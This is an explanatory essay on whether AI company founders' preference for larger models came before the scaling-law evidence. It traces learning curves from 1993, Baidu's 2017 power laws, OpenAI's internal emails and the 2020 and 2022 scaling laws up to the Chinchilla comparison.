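# Founders' preference for scale and the evidence from scaling laws in language models

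## What scale means, and four attitudes a founder can take to it

In artificial intelligence, scale means the size of a model, the amount of data it learns from, and the amount of computation used to train it. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have increased all three by huge factors since the late 2010s, and some of their founders wanted to do so before there were good measurements of how much the extra size would help. Sam Altman, OpenAI's co-founder and chief executive, said in a 2024 podcast, 20VC's *Sam Altman & Brad Lightcap @ OpenAI*, that when the company began, nobody there knew how predictably neural networks improved with scale, but "it was clear that like bigger was better".

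Altman's remark could be a report of findings or an expression of taste. He may have watched larger networks beat smaller ones and been passing on what he saw. Or he may prefer the larger option by habit, and would have done the same in shipping or retail. The difference matters to an investor or a regulator because experiments can support or refute a report, but not a taste. The remark may also be both, which would make it harder to assess.

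### Parameters, tokens, compute and loss

A language model is a very long arithmetical formula that takes in text and gives a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The formula contains adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start out random. In training, a computer runs the formula on a piece of real text, compares the probabilities with the token that actually followed, works out whether raising or lowering each parameter slightly would have made that token more probable, and shifts the parameter a little in that direction. It repeats this step an enormous number of times. Any grammar or geography the model ends up with comes from these shifts, since nobody writes in the rules or facts. This stage is called pretraining. The original scaling laws concern only pretraining, although companies now add later stages that reward the model for good answers.

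Researchers measure success in pretraining by the loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model sees the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate" coming next. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, averaged over every token in the text. A probability of one half contributes 0.69, one in ten contributes 2.30, and one in a hundred contributes 4.61, so lower is better and a confident wrong guess raises the average a lot. This average is also called log-perplexity. Researchers compute it on text that the model did not see in training, because a model could otherwise score well by memorising.

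GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020, gives a sense of the quantities. According to Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, it had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, mostly from filtered web pages, with books and Wikipedia added. (The 300 billion counts tokens processed, repeats included. Wikipedia went through more than three times, while more than half of the web text never came up at all.) The training compute follows from those two figures. To make a prediction, the computer does one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token, which is two operations. Working out the corrections costs about twice as much again, so another four. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

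6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ operations.

Brown and colleagues give 3.14 × 10²³ operations because they used a more exact parameter count, 174.6 billion. The estimate leaves out the attention operation, which they say usually accounts for less than a tenth of the total. A machine doing a million billion operations per second would need about ten years to finish the calculation, but OpenAI used many chips in parallel.

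The multiplication also shows that "bigger" is ambiguous. Doubling either the parameters or the tokens doubles the compute, so with a fixed amount of compute, a larger model must train on less text. In the same tables, a GPT-3 variant with about 2.7 billion parameters took roughly the same compute to train as an earlier model, RoBERTa-Large, with 355 million. The GPT-3 variant was more than seven times the size, but RoBERTa-Large trained on nearly seven times as many tokens. Which effort was "bigger" depends on whether one counts parameters or tokens, and researchers have since changed their minds about how best to divide compute between the two.

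In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss fell as a power law in the number of parameters. In a power law, multiplying one quantity by a given factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. Here, each doubling of the parameters multiplies the loss by about 0.95, as long as data and training time do not run short. If a model had a loss of 3.00, one twice its size would reach 2.85, one four times its size 2.71, and one eight times its size 2.57.

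The loss falls by the same five percent whether a model grows from one million parameters to two million or from one billion to two billion, and this regularity is why people speak of a law. But five percent is a small gain, and halving the loss takes between thirteen and fourteen doublings, or a model roughly ten thousand times as large. Enthusiasts and sceptics are looking at the same curve, but enthusiasts tend to dwell on its regularity and sceptics on how much larger the models have to be.

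### Four attitudes

People who favour large models are often grouped together as believers in scale, but such a person might have any of at least four things in mind, only two of which are claims about the world.

One attitude is a plain preference for scale, an inclination to choose the bigger option regardless of the evidence. Such a preference may be wise or foolish, but it isn't a factual claim that could be true or false. Altman said in Rescale's *Fireside Chat with Sam Altman*, a February 2020 conversation at a conference on large-scale computing, that the central lesson of his career had been to "scale things up more than you think". When he saw a rising curve, his default was to assume it would keep rising for a while. He had spent much of that career funding start-ups, so the lesson applies well beyond neural networks. His co-founder Greg Brockman appears to have a similar temperament.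 Lisa Su, who runs the chip maker AMD, told Fortune (2025) that partnerships like theirs usually start modestly and grow, but that Brockman wanted to go big from the outset.

The scaling hypothesis holds that general abilities come mainly from enlarging simple learning systems, with little need for new methods. *The Scaling Hypothesis* (Gwern, 2020), an essay written in response to GPT-3, sets out a strong version. Once researchers have a design they can apply fairly uniformly, they need only train ever larger networks, and ever more sophisticated behaviour will follow. The essay attributes a weaker version to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, in which the parts of an artificial mind will be very large but researchers still have to invent them one by one.

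Accepting a measured scaling law commits a person to much less, namely that a particular formula fits particular experiments. The law of Kaplan and colleagues relates loss to parameters, data and compute for one family of models over the range they tested, and it has no term for intelligence.

A founder who bets on scale commits money and staff on the assumption that more scale will be worthwhile. Gwern described OpenAI in 2020 as making a "startup-like bet" that the scaling hypothesis was true, without the funding that DeepMind had from Google. Gwern also quotes Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, on why others had not moved sooner. Sutskever said that the ideas were all there but large amounts of data and compute were missing, and that even with both, people needed the conviction that the combination would work.

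Each of these attitudes can occur without the others, as in the following four invented people. Ada loves big machines for their own sake. She doubts that size produces general intelligence, distrusts the published curves, and has no money to invest. Ben, a retired neuroscientist, regards the human brain as an enlarged monkey brain and is sure that a large enough network will match it. He thinks the loss curves measure the wrong thing, wishes nobody would build such networks, and has invested nothing. Carla, a statistician, has refitted the curves and finds them sound. She expects general intelligence to need new ideas, likes small, tidy models, and works for a university that doesn't buy models of any size. David, a fund manager, gives the scaling hypothesis a one-in-ten chance, finds the curves too weak as evidence to rely on, and would rather work with small firms. But he estimates that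 success would return fifty times his stake, which makes his expected return five times what he puts in, so he pays for a data centre.

David matters most for reading the news. A very large investment looks like evidence of very strong belief, and it need not be.

### From a falling curve to a bigger machine

Actual founders mostly hold several of these attitudes together, and they link them by an argument. Written out, it has four premises:

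1. Loss falls by a regular law as models, data and training compute grow.
2. The law continues beyond the range in which anyone has measured it.
3. Lower loss brings useful ability.
4. The gain is worth its cost.

Therefore, build bigger.

The published scaling laws bear directly on only the first premise, and a person can accept it and still reject any later one. On extrapolation, Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trend bending at the top of their range, but they also wrote that performance must eventually flatten out before the loss reaches zero. It must because text is never wholly predictable. For example, "I really like" might be followed by "chocolate" or "trains".

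Whether lower loss makes a model more capable is just as open to question. Raschka points out that log-perplexity measures next-token prediction and not success at tasks, though he also remarks on how well it has tracked perceived performance. Gwern gives a reason to expect that usefulness won't improve in proportion to the fall in loss. A model that learns only how often each letter and space occurs cuts its error from 8 to about 5 bits per character (another unit for the same kind of error), but its output is still gibberish. Learning to match "he" and "she" to the right names cuts the error by less than 0.02 bits per character, yet any reader would notice the difference.

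Whether scale is worth its cost depends on the alternatives. Altman conceded this in 2020, when he told Rescale that scaling "papers over other problems" and that its success might be keeping people from doing enough research on more efficient algorithms.

Five years later Altman made nearly the whole argument in public. In *Three Observations* (2025), an essay on the economics of AI, he wrote that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". He said that it appears one can spend arbitrary amounts of money and get continuous gains, and that the scaling laws that predict this are accurate over many orders of magnitude. He also wrote that the economic value of steadily rising intelligence grows faster than exponentially, and concluded that he saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop in the near future.

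Scaling laws predict loss, but Altman's essay substitutes "intelligence", which hides the third premise. "Arbitrary amounts" assumes the second, with "it appears" as the only hedge. The argument then depends heavily on the claim about value. If intelligence rises with the logarithm of resources, each equal step in intelligence costs a fixed multiple of the one before, such as ten million dollars, then a hundred million, then a billion. The spending pays off only if the value of each step rises about as steeply as its cost. It may, and the essay offers some support: by Altman's figures, the price of using AI of a given quality falls about tenfold a year, which leads people to use much more of it. But this is a claim about markets, which a curve of loss against compute can't establish.

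### Three senses of "separate"

Whether a founder's preference is separate from the evidence depends on what "separate" means, and the answer differs from one meaning to the next.

Neither a scaling law nor a preference for scale logically implies the other. Ada's love of large machines has no effect on any scaling curve, and a scaling law supports a recommendation only when combined with a view about what is worth paying for. Carla could accept every number in the paper by Kaplan and colleagues and still conclude that, with a five percent improvement per doubling, small models are the better buy.

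The historical test is whether the conviction or the measurements came first, and Altman's account to 20VC puts the conviction first. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, recalled in the same interview that the systems improved with scale "at first kind of unpredictably and then more predictably". The early conviction still had some basis, since Altman said he started the company because deep learning really seemed to be working and got better with scale. If he remembers correctly, a belief based on rough observation, and perhaps also on a taste for size, preceded the scaling laws. But he was recalling this after years of success, and people tidy such stories. By the time of GPT-3, conviction and measurement were both part of the work. In the paper's list of contributions, Brown and colleagues credit Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish with predicting that a giant language model would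 show continued gains, and with applying scaling laws to decisions about its size. The same list credits Sutskever as an early advocate of scaling.

The hardest practical question is whether an outsider can tell which attitude a founder holds. One founder may follow the measurements while another would build the largest possible model regardless. As long as the results favour larger models, both order the same computers and show investors the same graphs. They act differently only when results disappoint, or when they have to decide before there are any.

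A founder's choice of words doesn't settle which attitude they hold either. In February 2020 Altman presented scaling up as the lesson of his career, even though OpenAI researchers had published their scaling laws the month before. In a more recent talk at Stanford, which The Decoder covered in *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back*, he told critics that the data clearly supported continued scaling. He was giving the same advice for a different reason. The evidence may have grown stronger in the meantime, or perhaps critics expect data, while a friendly conference audience will accept a career lesson.

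Some of the people who measured the laws are also founders, which makes their arguments harder for an outsider to judge. Dario Amodei, who led the research on GPT-3 and co-authored both 2020 papers, later co-founded Anthropic, as did Kaplan and McCandlish. When one of them argues for a larger model, he has first-hand knowledge of the curves, but his company has also bet on them.

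## Belief in scale before 2020, and the evidence available then

Altman recalls that conviction came before measurement. Dated papers, emails and essays from before 2020 also let us compare what OpenAI's leaders wrote in a given year with what researchers had measured by then. Their belief that more data and larger networks reduce error had support going back decades. There was much less support for their belief that language models would keep improving at a predictable rate as they grew hundreds or thousands of times larger. Nobody had measured anything that could show whether growth would end in general intelligence.

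### Learning curves, 1993 to 2012

Researchers at AT&T Bell Laboratories were predicting how much a bigger training run would improve a network as early as 1993. They had 60,000 handwritten digits and many candidate networks for reading them, and training one network on the full set could take three weeks. Comparing the candidates on a small sample would have been faster but unreliable, because a network that leads at 10,000 examples may trail at 50,000. In *Learning Curves*, Cortes, Jackel and colleagues (1993) instead fitted a curve to a network's errors on small training sets and extended it to larger ones.

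They assumed that the error on unseen digits falls towards a floor while the error on the training digits rises towards the same floor. With *l* training examples:

test error = a + b/l^α

training error = a − b/l^α

Here *a* is the floor, and *b* and α are constants for a given network and task. The two errors add up to 2a, and their difference is 2b/l^α, which plots as a straight line on logarithmic axes. In a made-up example, a network trained on 10,000 examples misreads 3 percent of unseen digits and 1 percent of its training digits, so the floor is 2 percent and the gap between the errors is 2 points. If α is one half, four times the data halves the gap, so at 40,000 examples the network should misread 2.5 percent of unseen digits.

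Cortes and colleagues used three measurements of a new network to predict that, on the full database, it would make less than half as many errors as the old one. They then spent three weeks training it, and the result came close to the forecast. The new network was the old one with extra feature maps (banks of pattern detectors), so the larger network did better. But the formula behind the forecast predicts error from the size of the training set and has no term for the size of the network. It also gives each network a minimum error rate that more data cannot reduce.

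In 2001, Michele Banko and Eric Brill trained programs to choose between easily confused words on increasingly large portions of a billion-word collection of text. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) later judged in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* that the error in those results appeared to fall as a power law.

People usually date the deep-learning boom from AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network that Sutskever helped create. According to *The Scaling Hypothesis*, it trained on two gaming graphics cards that cost about $500 each. AlexNet was good evidence that neural networks deserved more computing power than they had been getting, but nobody could tell from a single success how much the next tenfold increase would help. Sutskever later said that the field in this period had the ideas but lacked conviction, though his own emails from a few years after AlexNet were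 more guarded.

### Emails and money, 2016 to 2018

In February 2016, two months after OpenAI's launch, Sutskever told Elon Musk, a co-founder and its main early donor, that they couldn't yet build AI because "we lack key ideas". Computers might also be too slow, he wrote, "but we can't tell". He thought large computing clusters were worth having but played "a less important role" than talented people. OpenAI (2024) published this email and several later ones in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* to rebut a lawsuit by Musk, so it had an interest in which ones it chose. But Sutskever wrote them years before the lawsuit, which makes them better evidence of his views at the time than most later accounts. The journalist Karen Hao, whom Brodsky interviewed for *Cracking the 'Empire of AI'*, describes him as a deep-learning absolutist who believed that a large enough network with enough data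 would eventually develop humanlike intelligence. That may describe his later views, but it doesn't fit the 2016 email.

Even so, OpenAI wanted computing power. In September 2016, Altman sent Musk the terms of a deal under which Microsoft would provide $60 million of computing for $10 million. The message is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

By June 2017 Sutskever had changed his emphasis. He told Musk that 95 percent of progress came from running big experiments quickly, and he wanted ten times as many GPUs (the graphics chips that train neural networks) within a month or two. He explained that until recently a large cluster could run many experiments at once but couldn't make a single one much bigger. Several groups had now learned to use hundreds of chips in one experiment, which could be a hundred times larger and take about as long. He also had evidence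 from OpenAI's project to play the video game Dota 2, where adding machines to an experiment made the program perform better.

He was right that the project would need more computing power. In June 2017, each experiment on the one-against-one game used at least a thousand processor cores, and Sutskever expected experiments on the five-a-side game to need at least ten times as much computing power each. OpenAI's five-a-side system eventually trained on 128,000 cores and 256 GPUs, according to PC Gamer's *Remember when OpenAI beat humans in Dota 2*.

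In July he set out a fuller case in an email about the business of building artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people across a very broad range of activities). He wrote that neural networks were an old and simple idea that had needed modern hardware to work. In his view, breakthroughs came from models that took seven to ten days to train, because researchers lose track of longer experiments and use a bigger model when experiments are shorter. Hardware speed therefore limits what they can discover. He listed several key ideas that were still missing, such as how a system could use what it knows about one thing to learn another, and how to make it curious. He expected researchers to find these ideas once they had fast enough machines, much as physicists with a big enough particle accelerator would quickly work out how the universe works.

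This view puts great faith in computing power, but it is closer to the weak scaling hypothesis than the strong one. In the weak version, which Gwern attributes to DeepMind, compute helps researchers search for the right algorithms. Sutskever's evidence was five years of history and estimates of how many chips Google and Facebook had. Those facts suggest that results had followed spending, but they don't show how much a system improves when its compute doubles. His forecasts went well beyond this evidence. He wrote that within three years robotics should be completely solved and AIs should consistently win programming competitions, but neither had happened by July 2020.

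In *OpenAI and Elon Musk*, OpenAI (2024) says the founders realised in early 2017 that AGI would take vast amounts of compute and "billions of dollars per year". In his July email, Sutskever called for hardware spending to rise exponentially, but his figures were smaller. He wanted to go from 600 GPUs to 5,000, which would cost up to $12 million to buy and another $5–6 million to run over the next year. He thought AGI could ultimately be built with less than $10 billion of hardware in total, but the published version of the email includes no calculation for that number. The figure of billions per year appears in a later message, which Musk sent in December 2018: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it."

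Musk's reason was mainly competition and had little to do with learning curves. In November 2015 he wanted to announce a $1 billion commitment because $100 million would sound "hopeless" beside what Google and Facebook were spending. In January 2018 he warned that without dramatic action everyone except Google would become irrelevant. Almost no measurement could refute this argument for spending, because a company in a race may have to match its rival's budget even if both get poor value from it.

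The founders discussed a for-profit company that could raise the money, but the talks broke down in September 2017 over how much control Musk would have. Much of Musk's testimony at the 2026 trial of his lawsuit concerned the search for funds to compete with Google, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026). Brockman testified that the founders held "intense" discussions in autumn 2017 about raising more money for AGI, according to Local News Matters. The article also quotes his journal from August 2017, in which he was considering his own financial prospects too.

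The money was not primarily for language models, either. When Brockman wrote to Musk in January 2018 about building custom hardware and a massive data centre, he described self-play, in which programs improve by competing against one another, as the "credible path". He cited Dota and AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, as evidence. In December 2018, Altman's update to Musk still began with Dota and robot hands before turning to language. He hoped OpenAI could generate short stories and build a good dialogue bot the following year.

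### What Baidu had measured by the end of 2017

The broadest evidence of the period came from the Chinese technology company Baidu. The 2016 paper on its speech recogniser Deep Speech 2, with Dario Amodei as first author, reported that errors fell as a power law as the training data grew, with the network held at 68 million parameters. One future founder had therefore published a small scaling result before OpenAI's talks about money began. In December 2017, Hestness and colleagues extended the method to four fields, using roughly fifty years of GPU time.

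They took a leading type of network for each task and divided its training data into portions. The smallest was a thousandth of the data or less, and each of the others was about twice the size of the one before. For each portion, they searched for the network size that made the fewest errors on a separate set of test examples, and they plotted that lowest error against the amount of data. In every field, the middle of the curve was a power law with a negative exponent. The further the exponent is from zero, the faster the error falls as data is added.

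| Task | Exponent | Fall in error when data doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next word | −0.066 | 4.5% |
| Predicting the next character | −0.094 | 6% |
| Translating German to English | −0.128 | 8.5% |
| Recognising speech | −0.299 | 19% |
| Classifying images | −0.309 | 19% |

The rows don't use the same measure of error, so small differences between them mean little. For images, the exponent changed from −0.309 to −0.488 when the network got five guesses instead of one. But language prediction improved much more slowly with added data than speech or images did. With an exponent of −0.066, halving the loss takes about fifteen doublings of the training text, or nearly 40,000 times as much. Hestness and colleagues wrote that language models would need significantly more data for a significant gain. An investor using this table in 2017 to look for quick returns would have chosen speech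 or images, but OpenAI eventually made its largest bet on language.

For a believer in scale, the most encouraging result was that better designs moved the curve down without making it steeper. Two different word-prediction networks had almost the same exponent. A change in the training procedure cut the character models' error by about 5 percent and left the slope nearly unchanged. If this held generally, a better design would reduce error once, while adding more data would keep reducing it. However, theory couldn't explain the exponents that Baidu found. It mostly predicted −0.5 or −1, far steeper than anything in the table.

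The language experiments were also small by later standards. The word models saw at most 40 percent of a billion-word collection, while GPT-3 later trained on several hundred times as much text. At the largest scales, errors rose above the trend line because larger networks were harder to train. Careful tuning closed much of the gap, but the biggest networks often ran out of GPU memory. Hestness and colleagues expected error to stop falling at some point, but they had not yet seen this happen in any real task.

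The main gap concerned network size. The team found that the best network grew more slowly than the data. In their simpler word model, doubling the text called for about 1.6 times as many parameters. This showed how large a network a given dataset needs, but not how much the error falls when only the network grows, or how to spend a fixed amount of compute. Researchers working on images knew that deeper and wider networks did better, but according to the 2021 thesis *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning*, earlier studies had not put the relationship into a form that could predict the error. Kaplan and colleagues supplied such a formula for language models in 2020.

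### The "Big Blob of Compute"

Amodei, by then at OpenAI, wrote an internal document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis" at around this time. His fullest description of it here is from memory, in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. The hypothesis was that clever techniques matter very little and only a few things matter a lot. "I think I listed seven of them," he said:

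1. the amount of raw compute
2. the quantity of data
3. the quality of the data and how broad a range it covers
4. how long training lasts
5. an objective that can keep scaling, such as predicting text or reaching a goal
6. and 7. techniques for keeping the arithmetic stable, so that the compute "flows" without running into problems.

Only the first, second and fourth items are clearly amounts. The others are conditions that must hold for larger amounts to help, and meeting them takes some skill. The number of parameters isn't listed separately, although more compute would normally allow a larger model. The document also covered much more than language. Amodei recalled it as a general statement, made when people were working on robotics, games and reasoning as separate problems, and he says he still holds the hypothesis for newer kinds of training.

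He gave Patel two conflicting dates for the document. He said he had held the hypothesis "all the way back in 2017", but also that GPT-1, the first model in OpenAI's GPT series, "had just come out" when he wrote it, and GPT-1 came out in June 2018. He said Rich Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" came a couple of years later, and it appeared in March 2019, which favours 2017. He also spoke of his colleague Alec Radford "doing GPT-1" in 2017, so he may have been thinking of the first results inside the company rather than the public release. He may also be a year off, and only a dated copy of the document could settle the question.

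The difference of a year matters because Baidu's paper appeared in between. If Amodei wrote the document in 2017, before that paper, he was generalising from Deep Speech, games and whatever he had seen at work. If he wrote it in the summer of 2018, he could also have drawn on Baidu's power laws from four fields. Either way, he wrote it well before the scaling laws for language models were published, and he claimed much more than Baidu had shown, since a falling error rate in speech recognition is weak evidence about reasoning or robots.

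Amodei also told Patel that when he "first saw the scaling back in 2019" he wasn't sure, and thought there was perhaps a 50 percent chance. He probably meant scaling in language models, because he had already seen a similar curve in Deep Speech 2 by 2016. That would fit with his having held the general hypothesis earlier. It is less clear what the 50 percent referred to. He was answering a question about how soon AI would amount to what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", but he may have had a vaguer outcome in mind in 2019. He was also recalling the number seven years later, after his company had prospered. If it is accurate, he was unsure but still far more hopeful than most of his colleagues in the field.

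### 2018 and 2019: more compute, two models and an essay

In May 2018 OpenAI published "AI and Compute", an analysis that *The Scaling Hypothesis* credits to Amodei and colleagues. They found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled about every 3.4 months since 2012, or more than tenfold a year. The analysis measured how much compute laboratories used, not what they gained from it. Such growth is compatible with excellent returns, but also with many researchers using more compute than their results justified.

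In the think-tank study *AI and Compute*, Lohn and Musser (2022) estimated that one of the largest models of 2020 used 600,000 times as much compute as the model that had popularised deep learning in 2012, a doubling roughly every five months. They judged that this growth could not continue for long. A reader in 2018 could therefore have taken the trend in compute as a reason to spend more or as a warning that the increases would soon have to end.

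GPT-1 and GPT-2 provided evidence about language. GPT-1 was trained mostly on literary text, which Amodei recalled as fan fiction, and improvement on that text didn't carry over well to other kinds. OpenAI trained GPT-2, which came out in February 2019 with 1.5 billion parameters, on web pages linked from Reddit. Amodei recalled to Patel that GPT-2 could continue the pattern in a list of house sizes and prices, doing a rough version of a statistical method that nobody had taught it.

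That must have been persuasive to someone inside the company. But GPT-2 was more than ten times the size of GPT-1 and was trained on much broader data, so comparing the two can't show which change caused the improvement. Amodei attributes this early generalisation to the breadth of the text, which supports his third factor at least as much as his first.

A month after GPT-2, Sutton, a leading researcher in reinforcement learning, published "The Bitter Lesson". He argued from seventy years of AI research that general methods that use growing computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge of a subject. Chess programs that searched through huge numbers of moves had defeated programs designed around expert understanding, and he saw the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He called the lesson bitter because researchers kept building their own knowledge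 into systems and losing to simpler methods with more compute.

Sutton's history is a reason to prefer methods that can use more compute. But it contains no formula, and a list of famous victories may leave out cases in which extra compute achieved little. It also doesn't point to language models in particular, which are the main thing companies have scaled up. Although Sutton wrote the best-known essay in favour of computation, Patel, who interviewed him in 2025, describes him as sceptical of language models. Patel summarises the objection as roughly that a system with the core of human learning wouldn't need billions of dollars of data and compute to learn to use a spreadsheet.

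### The bet that richer laboratories declined

Gwern's 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* asks why OpenAI had built GPT-3 when Google and DeepMind had more money, staff and chips. Cost was a poor explanation, since the essay estimates that training cost around $5 million and took only twice the compute OpenAI had estimated for AlphaGo Zero, a Go program DeepMind built in 2017. Gwern thought the rivals lacked OpenAI's belief in scale. In his view, Google Brain, Google's other AI laboratory, was too focused on practical products, while DeepMind held only the weaker version of the hypothesis and could be patient because Google funded it.

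Gwern argued that OpenAI, by contrast, had little to lose, because it could never have beaten DeepMind at DeepMind's own approach. If scaling failed, OpenAI would have remained behind. As support, Gwern noted that five months after GPT-3, no other laboratory had produced a comparable model with more than 17 billion parameters, about a tenth of GPT-3's size.

The argument explains the difference in behaviour well, but its evidence about beliefs is indirect. Gwern inferred disbelief from what the laboratories hadn't built and from researchers' dismissive remarks on Twitter. A laboratory might accept that larger language models would improve and still think it had better uses for its chips. The point that OpenAI had little to lose also weakens the case that it was unusually certain. A company with few other ways to win can sensibly bet on something unlikely to work, so the 50 percent odds Amodei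 remembered would have been more than enough.

In the essay, Gwern admits having expected the improvement to start tapering off by about 100 billion parameters. Gwern also knew of no one who had predicted quantitatively that GPT-3's abilities would appear where they did.

The plans for AGI are the clearest case of belief coming before evidence. In 2017 Sutskever gave a hardware budget and a timetable for AGI, which no learning curve described, and Musk wanted to spend at Google's level regardless of the curves. Amodei's hypothesis also covered far more than anyone had tested. The narrower belief that more data and compute would reduce error did have evidence behind it. Bell Labs had used a learning curve to decide on a training run in 1993, and Baidu had fitted learning curves in four fields before GPT-1 came out.

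Companies evidently needed more than that evidence to act on it. Baidu published its results in December 2017, but neither Baidu nor any other company had matched GPT-3 by the autumn of 2020. OpenAI's leaders first scaled up game-playing programs, then turned to scaling language models before they had a formula for how much a larger model would improve. Their own staff published that formula in January 2020.

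## What the scaling laws of 2020 and 2022 found about size

OpenAI's 2020 formula gave people who favored large models their first usable numbers, and OpenAI recommended using most of any increase in training compute to make the model bigger. Two years later, researchers at DeepMind ran larger experiments and concluded that the biggest models of the day, including their own, had far too many parameters for the amount of text they were trained on. Both groups found that more training compute lowers the loss, but they disagreed about how to divide it between adding parameters and training on more text. In 2020, someone who simply liked big models would have made the same choice as someone who followed the measurements, but after 2022 their choices would have differed.

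### The laws of 2020

Kaplan and colleagues worked with transformers, the kind of network behind GPT-3 and most language models since. They used between 22 million and 23 billion tokens from web pages linked on Reddit, and their largest model was about the size of GPT-2. They fitted a separate power law for each thing that can hold a model back:

loss = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076 when the model has too few parameters

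loss = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095 when it has too little text

loss = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050 when compute is short and researchers divide it in the best way

N is the number of parameters, D the number of tokens, and C the training compute in petaflop-days (one petaflop-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations). The large constants depend on how the researchers split text into tokens, so the exponents matter more. Ten times the parameters multiplies the loss by 10^−0.076, or 0.84, a fall of 16 percent. Ten times the text lowers it by 20 percent. Ten times the compute multiplies it by 10^−0.050, or 0.89, a fall of only 11 percent. A loss of 3.00 would drop to 2.67 with ten times the compute and to 2.38 with a hundred times. The loss falls least with compute because compute must be split between parameters and tokens, while each of the other laws assumes that everything else is unlimited.

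The shape of the network mattered much less than its size. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3 percent of the loss of GPT-2's design, which has 48 narrower ones. That fits the scaling hypothesis well, but design still had some effect. The LSTM, an older type of network, matched transformers on the first tokens of a passage but fell behind on later ones.

Kaplan and colleagues found that, to get the lowest loss from a fixed amount of compute C, the number of parameters should grow as C^0.73 and the number of training tokens as C^0.27. With ten times the compute, a laboratory should make its model about 5.4 times as large and train it on about 1.9 times as much text. They wrote that "big models may be more important than big data." They also recommended stopping training early, at a loss about 10 percent above what the model would eventually reach.

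*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook-style account, points out that this looks odd beside the exponents, since the loss falls faster with text (0.095) than with parameters (0.076). The explanation is that the text law describes a model that goes over a limited collection until it stops improving. The budget advice rests on another equation, for a model that always has fresh text but a limited number of training steps, S:

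loss = (6.5 × 10¹³ / N)^0.077 + (2,100 / S)^0.76

Training for ten times as many steps cuts the second term, the extra loss from stopping early, by more than 80 percent, while using ten times as many parameters cuts the first term by only 16 percent. The second term therefore soon becomes negligible. After that, only a bigger model reduces the loss much, so long training wastes compute if the equation is right.

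Kaplan and colleagues qualified the advice. They calculated that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs at most 20 percent more compute to reach the same loss, so a laboratory could miss the best size widely and use little extra compute. They added that a smaller model is useful once one counts the cost of running it. They also noticed that with text growing so slowly, two of their laws would contradict each other at around a trillion parameters.

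Few of these qualifications affected what companies built. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) says that the 2020 law influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models. The figures below are from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), the DeepMind paper that challenged the law. The last column follows from the other two.

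| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Jurassic-1 | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

Before Chinchilla, some of the growth in model size exceeded even what the 2020 scaling law recommended. Megatron-Turing NLG, built by Microsoft and Nvidia, took about 2.7 times the training compute of GPT-3. Under the 2020 exponents, that increase called for 2.1 times GPT-3's parameters and 1.3 times its tokens. Microsoft and Nvidia instead tripled the parameters and used slightly less text. They may have wanted the record for size, or good text may have been harder to find than chips. The 2020 law also implied that a somewhat oversized model is only slightly less efficient,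 so the choice is weak evidence of a preference for size.

### Chinchilla

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. Most had over 500 million parameters, while many of the models used to derive the 2020 law had under 100 million. The team used three methods to estimate the best model size for a given amount of compute.

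"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" (2022) estimated the best model size for a given amount of compute in three ways. In the first, the researchers trained models of fixed sizes for four different lengths of time each and found which run had the lowest loss at each level of compute. In the second, they trained models of many sizes at each of nine compute budgets. Loss was lowest at an intermediate size, because a model that is too small can't make full use of its text and one that is too large gets too little text. In the third, they fitted a single formula to all the final losses.

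The best number of parameters grew as C^0.50 by the first method, C^0.49 by the valleys and C^0.46 by the formula, far below the 0.73 of 2020. Parameters and tokens should therefore grow at about the same rate. The two laws soon lead to very different models:

| Increase in compute | 2020 law: parameters | 2020 law: tokens | 2022 law: parameters | 2022 law: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | × 5.4 | × 1.9 | × 3.2 | × 3.2 |
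| 100 times | × 29 | × 3.5 | × 10 | × 10 |
| 1,000 times | × 155 | × 6.5 | × 32 | × 32 |

After a thousandfold increase in compute, a laboratory following the 2020 law would train a model about five times as large as a laboratory following the 2022 law would, on a fifth as much text.

The fitted formula shows where the loss comes from:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The 1.69 is an estimate of the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The middle term is the loss added by having a limited number of parameters, and the last is the loss added by training on a limited number of tokens. Increasing either number shrinks only its own term.

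DeepMind had recently built Gopher, so Hoffmann and colleagues spent about the same compute again on a model a quarter of the size, which they called Chinchilla. The formula gives these losses for the two:

Gopher: 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 = 1.99

Chinchilla: 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94

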